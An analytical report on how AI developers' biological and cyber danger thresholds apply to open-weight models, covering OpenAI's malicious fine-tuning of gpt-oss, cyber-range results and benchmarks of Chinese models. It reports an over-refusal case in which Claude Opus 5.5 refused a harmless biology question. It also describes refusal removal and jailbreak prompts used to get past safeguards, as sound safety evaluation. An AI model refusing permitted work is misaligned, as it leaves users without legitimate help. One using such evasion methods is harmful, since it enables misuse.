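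Under OpenAI's own rules, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should also train the model further. So if OpenAI published the weights of one of its closed models, it could not simply reuse the old classification. It is hard to see why that classification should carry over more easily to another company's weights.

### Thresholds that change

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as a conditional promise, which works best when people know in advance what would trigger it.

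Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its changelog dates the main move away from prespecified evaluations to October 2024, when the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold. The policy in force when Anthropic classified Opus 4 therefore had no fixed list of tests either, although Anterola and colleagues present the current policy's lack of detail as a break with earlier versions. The numerical marks came from the documentation for Opus 4.

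The threshold's wording changed after Opus 4, and by July 2026 it no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 definition covered obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, while the 2026 one requires creating or obtaining "and" deploying it. On a strict reading, a model that helps only with production crosses the older threshold but not the newer one. The difference may be accidental, since Anthropic used both forms in the same 2025 report. Anterola and colleagues' summary adds to the confusion by listing Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 as a precaution, although Anthropic made no such finding and did not yet use that name.

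Since October 2024, an AI Safety Level (ASL) has referred to a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. People who call an open-weight model "ASL-3" usually mean that it has the abilities that led Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, but the label now means that the model has the safeguards themselves, which an open-weight model cannot have.

Anthropic's recommendation for other developers is also written for closed models. Under it, a developer at the lower threshold should argue that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Those two routes leave out the many people who download open weights freely and run them without the developer's products. The intention is easy to extend to open models, but the wording would have to change.

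In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its upper biological threshold, read literally, described significant help that "many models already" gave, but that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. It concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold. An outsider who applied the text literally to a strong open model could easily have concluded that the model did. In May, Anthropic reworded the threshold to require more help from the model but less severe harm. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

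OpenAI revised its thresholds too, in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the reduction of its levels to two, High and Critical. The revision also moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the categories that have thresholds.

Revising a threshold can improve it. Anthropic argues that predefined tests may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. This is reasonable for a company judging its own next model, but anyone else who classifies a model as "over Anthropic's threshold" has to include a date and a version.

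### Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5

Two closed models show how much these differences matter. In November 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its lower biological threshold. Three months earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 Thinking as High. Yet Gemini 3 Pro, despite its lower classification, scores 153.4 on Epoch's general index, above GPT-5's 150.0.

The decisions may differ because Gemini 3 Pro is weaker in biology. A gap of 3.4 points is also small on an index whose uncertainty interval for Opus 4 alone is 10 points wide. But the two companies could have reached these decisions even if the models were identical. OpenAI made its designation as a precaution, and Google could have stated that its model had not reached the threshold while still having some doubt.

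Suppose each company estimated a 20% chance that its model had crossed the threshold. A company that designates a model unless it can rule out the danger would designate its model, but a company that requires the danger to be more than 50% likely would not. Google can also register concern earlier through an early-warning alert, which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Parity with GPT-5 suggests that Kimi K2.6 belongs under stricter safeguards, while parity with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that it does not. Whoever makes the argument can therefore choose the conclusion by choosing the reference model.

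### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The other case concerns cyber attacks. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in the same month but had no cyber threshold to apply to it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had said that cyber abilities could pose serious risks, but had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. It dropped the category in version 3.0, and the July 2026 version still lacks it.

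The best public comparison uses a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected the following results for runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column gives exact 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

| Model | Complete attacks | Interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
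| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Reported counts for the last two models vary. UK AISI first reported three complete attacks for Mythos Preview and later six. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's documentation lists two, while a UK AISI post from May 2026 reportedly gives three. Anterola and colleagues also give Mythos Preview an average of 22 steps per run, which is hard to reconcile with six complete attacks. Those six runs would account for 192 of the 220 steps across all ten runs, leaving an average of seven for the other four. The average probably comes from the earlier evaluation.

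Even with counts of six and two, equally capable models would show a gap this large about one time in six, so the range alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was stronger. But on the counts least favourable to Mythos Preview, three each, it matched GPT-5.5, and only GPT-5.5 triggered a formal threshold.

Anthropic could still take precautions, and it says it remains free to delay or restrict a model when no rule requires it. But the missing designation shows that a developer's silence about a danger does not mean the developer has ruled it out. If an open model matched Mythos Preview at cyber attacks, the fact that Mythos Preview had crossed no threshold would not show that the open model was harmless. The same caution applies to other developers, since a METR survey that Anterola and colleagues cite found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve published safety policies.

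### Whether a shared meaning is enough for a warning

Someone could accept all these differences and still argue that a warning doesn't need a common test. Whether Kimi K3 could seriously help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon is a factual question, and Moonshot can't dismiss it just because OpenAI or Anthropic put it in a policy first. When two companies with partly different tests both find that they can't rule this out for models of a certain strength, a third company with a model of the same strength has a reason to check.

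This seems right for a warning, which needs only a probability too high to ignore. Much of the disagreement about burdens of proof then no longer matters. If Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro because it required stronger evidence than OpenAI did, its decision gives little reassurance to a developer whose model resembles GPT-5. But the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used SecureBio's virology test and both had reasons to designate their models early that had little to do with the models themselves.

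Where thresholds share a meaning, outsiders can ask another developer whether its model crosses the threshold, but the answer must come from evidence about that model. This reasoning doesn't extend to cyber, where Anthropic has no threshold to compare. At the upper biological level, Google has no equivalent threshold, and OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model connected to equipment that makes a dangerous agent without human help, a case Anthropic's wording leaves out.

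### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues go further and propose that every developer use the same minimum threshold and the same way of measuring it. Developers could still set stricter thresholds.

The lowest of the proposed cyber thresholds uses the 32-step range. A model reaches it when its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed supporting software and a number of attempts announced beforehand. The budget has to be fixed because results improved by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Higher thresholds would cover the independent discovery of software flaws and complete attacks on well-defended targets.

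This rule would remove several of the obstacles. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered safeguards, regardless of their developers' policies. An evaluator with access to the range could apply the same rule to an open model. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on long cyber exercises, and Opus 4.5 never completed this attack in 15 attempts. If the two models also perform similarly on this range, GLM-5.2 would probably fall below the minimum.

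The statistical rule needs repair, though. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. One complete attack in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%. If the lower end had to exceed 5% instead, a model would need three successes in ten, and GPT-5.5's status would depend on whether it had two or three, which is disputed. Unlucky runs are also a problem, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

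Anterola and colleagues support the proposal with an estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the use of AI for defence. They point out that the trigger is based on the change from no complete attacks to some, so it doesn't depend on this figure.

Nobody can currently enforce the minimum. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a common standard, so a developer with a lax framework has few commitments it could be penalised for breaking.

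For biology, the method provides only a specification. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. A model would cross the minimum if the 90th percentile of the overall gain exceeded a ratio set in advance, provided the gain came from the stages that now hold attackers back. Nobody has published estimates that cover every stage, start from an explicit baseline and have support across companies. Biology also has no counterpart to the cyber range.

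The paper proposes a minimum to make thresholds comparable, and offers Anthropic's mark of 2 as an example of a suitable ratio. But that mark comes from the trial with experts, not novices, and it compares scores on a written protocol, while the proposed minimum concerns the chance of completing an attack.

The 90th-percentile rule can also put an open model over the threshold mainly because nobody has studied it. Suppose the threshold is 2 and experts' best estimate of the gain is 1.3 for each of two models. The 90th percentile might be 1.7 for a model they know well and 2.5 for one they know little about, so only the second would cross the threshold. This could happen to a developer that published weights without much testing, and better evidence could bring its model back under.

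## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss against its own threshold

gpt-oss-120b avoids most of the problems of applying one company's threshold to another company's model, because OpenAI trained the open model, wrote the threshold and classified the nearest closed models. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI also trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible and tested it, which goes further than comparing released models can.

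### The assumed adversary

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, so the adversary could spend roughly as much on modifying the model as OpenAI spent on computing for the original run.

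OpenAI first trained the model until it almost never refused, which barely affected its general science scores. It then trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser, and added practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols because early versions trailed the experts most at that task. OpenAI used in-house training methods that few adversaries could match in 2025, and kept the resulting weights private.

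For comparison, the team tested a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what someone could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. It also tested three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without extra training. When these models refused, the team used prompts designed to get around the refusals.

### What the training achieved

The results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, which the rest of this section calls the trained gpt-oss, were as follows:

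| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long-form threat questions | Below | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below | Significantly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |

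The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them. After training, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. But on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which both involve finding what went wrong in a procedure, the trained model still scored below the experts despite targeted practice. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help on the tacit knowledge test either.

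Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Their cyber experiment fits that explanation, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and seldom benefited from browsing, and the extra training hardly raised its scores. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses on long tasks, such as stopping too soon. So the training seems to have released abilities that gpt-oss already had more than it added new ones.

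The one-point lead of gpt-oss over o3 on tacit knowledge should count as a tie, because it disappears between two versions of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version. The model card used the release version, and there o3 has the highest score on that test.

The averages on SecureBio's tests are also imprecise. If each of the four tests had 100 questions and two models scored differently on a fifth of them, the 95% interval for their average difference would be about 4 points either way. A lead of 3 to 5 points over R1-0528 is at the edge of what such tests can detect, and a result "about level with o3" is compatible with a gap of similar size.

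Besides running exams, SecureBio gave the models long design tasks and had people question them. OpenAI reports that in this wider assessment the trained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This fits a common pattern in which an open model matches a closed one on short questions but falls behind on longer work.

### Half the biology data, about the same biology

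As a precaution, OpenAI removed hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the model knew less biology as a result, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model that scores about the same in general science and mathematics. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, the two models did about equally well on the biology tests.

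Halving a dataset is a weak way to remove knowledge. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the fact disappears only once in 1,024 cases. A fact that appears in a single document disappears half the time, so halving would mostly affect rare knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment found large losses of hazardous knowledge, but it had tried to remove all the relevant text.

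Wallace and colleagues read the o4-mini result as a sign that filtering brought no easy gains in safety. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the difference they state between the two models is the halving, and they don't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the hazard filters. They also suggest that an adversary might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable, and the o4-mini comparison provides little evidence against that.

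The result mildly supports the second premise. Two models with equal general scores were also about equal in biology, despite a deliberate difference in their training data. But this is only one pair of models from one developer, and they probably had much else in common.

### o3, ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged o3 to be below High, although OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold soon. In August the group concluded that even the trained gpt-oss had not reached High. Beside the High labels that OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 Thinking, these verdicts look odd:

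| Model | Biology results compared with o3 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | About level, better where a task needs many sources | Treated as High |
| Trained gpt-oss | About level on SecureBio's tests, lower on most of OpenAI's | Below High |
| GPT-5 Thinking | About level on SecureBio's tests | Treated as High |

ChatGPT agent and o3 performed similarly on some virology questions. SecureBio gave the agent 15 questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that o3 usually answered correctly. According to OpenAI, the agent also failed the hard ones and answered the easy ones correctly.

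Even if the trained gpt-oss equals o3 within some margin, and o3 equals ChatGPT agent within the same margin, it doesn't follow that gpt-oss belongs with ChatGPT agent under High safeguards, because the differences can add up. Suppose two models count as equal if their scores are within 5 points of each other, and three models score 40, 44 and 48. The first equals the second and the second equals the third, but the first and third are 8 points apart. Across *n* such comparisons with a margin of *m*, the first and last models can differ by as much as *n* × *m*.

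Measurement error also grows with each comparison in the chain. If two independent comparisons are each accurate to within 5 points, the implied comparison between the two ends of the chain is accurate only to within √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points.

In this case the two gaps add up, since ChatGPT agent did somewhat better than o3 and the trained gpt-oss somewhat worse. OpenAI could therefore consistently place the threshold just above o3, so that ChatGPT agent crosses it and gpt-oss does not. GPT-5 Thinking is harder to reconcile with that threshold, because it was about level with o3 on the four SecureBio tests also used on the trained gpt-oss, yet OpenAI put it under High safeguards, mainly to prepare for future updates.

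Whether gpt-oss appears to cross the threshold thus depends on the reference model. It looks like a model below the threshold when compared with o3, but like one for which OpenAI could not rule the threshold out when compared with GPT-5 Thinking on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues chose o3 as their closed reference, although they mention that OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High. A direct comparison with the agent would have been more informative, because the agent's main advantage over o3 was in finding and combining sources, and the team had trained gpt-oss specifically to browse better.

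A better argument for OpenAI's verdict than parity is that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 in any relevant respect. Unlike "about equal to", "no more capable than" is transitive, so if o3 is below the threshold, gpt-oss is too. The scores mostly support the claim that gpt-oss is no more capable, apart from the tie on tacit knowledge and the rough equality on SecureBio's tests. The assumption that o3 is below the threshold is less secure. OpenAI itself thought o3 was nearly at the threshold, and Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that o3 had already crossed it at perhaps 35%.

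### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, to examine its method. It did not ask them to repeat the experiment, citing the resources this kind of training requires. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and they had an hour to ask the team questions.

The review had other limits. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

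The reviewers had some influence within those limits. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve they had marked as urgent. OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and an uncontaminated test of protocol troubleshooting, replaced an outdated virology test, and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It counts eight of its own as implemented and one urgent item as partly addressed.

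OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- One was to apply a method that picks the best of several attempts to all of the tests. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
- The last was to measure how well an open model fills in for a closed one that refuses. OpenAI said that closed models already answer nearly all of its harmless test questions, so the measurement would show little.

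OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA mattered most for the classification. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had dropped it, the case for putting o3 and gpt-oss below High would have rested largely on the new TroubleshootingBench. The sources also describe the ProtocolQA baselines differently. The model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score and 42% as the median, while Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the 80th-percentile expert's score. The trained gpt-oss scored below both figures, but a model that scored between them would be harder to classify.

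OpenAI's answer about filling in for refusals is reasonable as a comment on its tests, but the danger remains unmeasured. Someone who asks a strong closed model everything it will answer, and uses gpt-oss only for the rest, might get further than with gpt-oss alone, even if gpt-oss is weaker than o3 on every test. Testing with questions that closed models answer freely can't measure how much further.

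METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them, its reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders can't check that OpenAI applied the threshold correctly, even in this case, where the same company made the model and set the threshold.

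### Ways the worst case could be worse

The study was meant to find an upper limit on what an adversary could achieve, but several design choices could have made its estimate too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that the software around the model was simple. In other studies, more elaborate software that divides a job among several copies of a model has improved results.

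The assumed adversary also leaves out some plausible actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. A malicious person would then not need millions of dollars, because a well-funded company would have unintentionally paid for the expensive part. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of the test.

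The August 2025 verdict is also limited to what OpenAI could get out of the model with that year's methods. The weights will still be available when training is cheaper and methods are better.

### The case for release

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss was below High, and it also assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. It found that on most tests, at least one existing open model came near the specially trained gpt-oss without any such training. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may contribute a small amount of new capability but doesn't substantially advance the frontier.

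"At least one existing open model" can mean a different model on each test. This is fair for separate questions, since an adversary can download all the rivals and use the best one for each, but it is less fair for a long project in which one model has to do many things well. No single rival came close on every test, and on TroubleshootingBench even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than all three.

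OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out in July. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then and never tested the two new models, so the claim that they were competitive with the trained gpt-oss rests on OpenAI's own follow-up tests. The external evidence alone would have shown the trained gpt-oss slightly ahead of the best open model available.

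OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because a finding of High would probably have ended the planned release. To its credit, it published results that count against it, such as the TroubleshootingBench lead, and listed the advice it had rejected. But it ran the tests itself, had an internal group interpret them, and kept the criteria private.

The rival models were tested without malicious fine-tuning and mostly without a browser, so their scores understate what an adversary could get from them, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This flaw in the comparison strengthens the case for release, because if the rivals' true worst case is higher than the tests show, gpt-oss adds even less to what was already available.

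OpenAI cleared gpt-oss because it was still at or below o3 after malicious fine-tuning. Its rivals Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were already competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss without such fine-tuning. Even a small improvement from it might have put them above o3, and then OpenAI's argument for clearing gpt-oss would not have applied to them.

It is uncertain how much the rival models would have improved. Part of the gain for gpt-oss came from removing refusals, and OpenAI's prompts had already got around many of the rivals' refusals. Their remaining room for improvement was mainly in browsing. A better browsing set-up might have added a few points, about the size of the gaps at issue. To estimate this for DeepSeek's model, the team included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on the original R1, but had no similar stand-in for Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

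The study offers some reassurance about gpt-oss, but not the same reassurance about the three models OpenAI used to justify releasing it, because OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The study therefore doesn't show that open models of mid-2025 were below the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on such comparisons indefinitely, because a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability even if each adds only a little to the last. OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent as High capability on similar reasoning a few weeks earlier.

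### After the release

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) published the study again at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. The 2025 abstract ended by saying that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The 2026 abstract instead says that the results led the team to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". It reports the same comparisons with o3 and the open models.

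It is unclear whether OpenAI or anyone else has repeated the full method on an open model released in 2026. OpenAI has since trained gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy, from gpt-oss and compared their baseline safety with that of the originals. That comparison is useful for the models' intended job, but it doesn't measure what an adversary could modify them to do.

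Repeating the test matters more now because open models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small ones might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer without OpenAI's training methods could still run a cheaper test on a helpful-only version of its model with good search tools. This would probably capture much of the gain in biology, since most of that gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. If the helpful-only version scored above o3, the developer could no longer use OpenAI's argument. If it scored well below, the developer would need the more expensive training to see whether the gap holds.

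## What is known about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai models

Outsiders have tested the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 fairly thoroughly for cyber ability, but there is less evidence about their biological ability. Some of that evidence shows only how readily the models answer sensitive questions, which people can easily mistake for how much biological knowledge the models have.

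### SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2

In August 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two closed models in both fields and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

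This is better evidence than a general index because it includes biology, but "a few months behind" is ambiguous. It could mean that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had reached the level of the closed models released that April, or that it was still a few months' progress short of them. The second reading fits better in cyber, where CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development.

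If the second reading also holds in biology, GLM-5.2 resembles closed models from around the start of 2026, which are still newer than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI first put under stricter safeguards in mid-2025. So on either reading, SaferAI's result suggests that GLM-5.2 has caught up with those mid-2025 models in biology, at least on the tasks SaferAI chose.

Opus 4.7 refused so often that the unfinished cyber benchmark provides almost no information about the model's capabilities. Any claim about how close GLM-5.2 comes to Opus 4.7 in cyber must therefore be based on other tests.

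### What CAISI's biology questions measure

CAISI asked GLM-5.2, other Chinese open-weight models and American closed models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer questions than the American models and answered in more detail, but it blocked more than the other Chinese models. CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, but these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

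Other language models graded the answers for compliance. For detail, CAISI counted how many of the keywords expected for each question appeared in the answer. It states that the test assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". A wrong answer would therefore get full marks on both measures if it complied with the request and contained all the expected keywords.

The share of questions a model answers correctly is *w* × *a*, where *w* is the share it is willing to answer and *a* is the share of its answers that are correct. A model that answers 90% of the questions and gets 40% of those right has a total of 36% correct, and so does a model that answers 45% and gets 80% of those right. But if the models are open-weight, someone can train away their refusals, which raises *w* to nearly 1. The first model would then answer about 40% of the questions correctly and the second about 80%. CAISI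 measured something close to *w* and did not measure *a*, which largely determines how dangerous an open-weight model could become.

CAISI also compared the models as people would normally use them. The American models ran with their public safeguards, including any classifiers their developers had set up for the field. The Chinese models ran without additional filters, as they would on a user's own computer. The result therefore indicates what an ordinary user can get by asking, but not whether GLM-5.2 knows more or less biology than an American model.

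The refusal rate was zero on SaferAI's tasks and much higher on some of CAISI's, but both results can be accurate. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single-message requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten long exploit-development tasks of up to 300 messages each. GLM-5.2 apparently reacts more to a stated bad intention than to the work itself, and a malicious user has no reason to state one.

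### Biology scores

Reflection AI's virology comparison is more useful for judging ability. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 all scored far higher than experts. V4 Pro scored 52% on 107 questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 62%, and even the lower end is about twice the experts' score.

GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.0% on the text questions of SecureBio's virology test in 2025, and that score falls within V4 Pro's interval. The two sets of questions differ, so the results don't show that the models are equally capable. But the results make it hard for DeepSeek to argue that its model knows too little virology to matter.

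Comparing an open model with Claude Opus 4 is difficult even when both are given the same questions. SecureBio gave its molecular biology test to a pre-release OpenAI model, which answered every question and scored 56.2%. Only Opus 4 had scored higher on the questions it answered, but it had refused more than half the test. If, for illustration, Opus 4 refused 55% of the questions and got 60% of the rest right, it would score 27% with refusals counted as wrong and 82% with refusals counted as right. An open model that scored 50% would fall between those two scores. The 60% could also overstate Opus 4's ability, because the questions it answered may have been the easier ones.

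*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small experiment by working biologists in which several models researched a laboratory method used in clinical diagnostics and wrote a report on it. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, although the question was harmless.

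The two open models scored 85% at the maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran at the high setting. At the high setting, Kimi K3 scored 75%, the same as Opus 5, though users are free to choose the maximum. The experiment used only one question and one grader, so it is no basis for ranking the models. But Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and two open models did work of about the same quality on this task, with DeepSeek's answer costing five cents.

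The most useful evidence would be a set of biology tests that one organisation runs on every model in the same way. SecureBio has started to publish something like this, a dashboard with more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies, all run in identical configurations. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. A biology index is a much better basis for the second premise than a general one because strength in mathematics or coding can't raise it, though it still combines many kinds of biology in one number.

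### How open models perform in cyber

The cyber evidence is better because two government institutes tested open and closed models on the same tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

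UK AISI gave every model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test specific skills. A data analyst could manage the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro was comparable to the older Opus 4.5.

On the 32-step simulated corporate network, V4 Pro did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long project going. The security company Irregular, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, also found that the model did best on short, bounded tasks, though it still reached meaningful intermediate results on the tasks it failed.

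GLM-5.2 matched two closed models on the narrow tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its system card, while Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold for Opus 4.6 to cross.

Kimi K3 is stronger. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the leading American models:

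| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 is clearly behind the American models. It succeeded at none of 41 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, while the American models averaged 49%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 therefore can't be given the same classification as the strongest closed models of mid-2026 on the grounds that it matches them.

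Kimi K3 is closer to slightly older models. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, which would put Kimi K3 6 to 9 points behind them. These figures come from two rounds of testing and may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between rounds.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classified as High in cyber, did so twice in ten by OpenAI's count. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, so these results don't distinguish the two models. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which one success is enough to cross the lowest cyber threshold. Kimi K3 would cross it under that rule, but not under one that required three successes in ten.

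The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, but they call their assessment preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall position on CAISI's cyber scale is based on ExploitBench alone. They note that the simulated network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

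### Why the cyber gap says little about biology

UK AISI warns that its post covers only cyber and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also covers only cyber. Neither document shows whether Chinese models are four to seven months behind in biology as well.

An open-weight model that matches a safeguarded closed model overall may not cross the same danger thresholds, because developers can improve a model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities separately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the gains were in coding and tool use. GLM-5.3 effectively ties with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. But such training probably adds little knowledge of virology, so GLM-5.3's biology capabilities are likely to be close to GLM-5.2's, even though its cyber skill and general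 score rose.

Low prices also matter more in cyber. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the simulated network costs about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, someone could make 71 with V4 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 would be about 76%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 7%, and V4 Pro's poor average on the simulated network suggests that its true chance per attempt may be even lower.

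A failed attempt in a laboratory sets a person back days or weeks, and the cause may not be obvious. Repeated attempts therefore help much less than they do in cyber, and reliable advice matters more. A model that is useful in cyber because it can make many quick attempts could still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A model could also give sound laboratory advice but be poor at sustained work on a computer.

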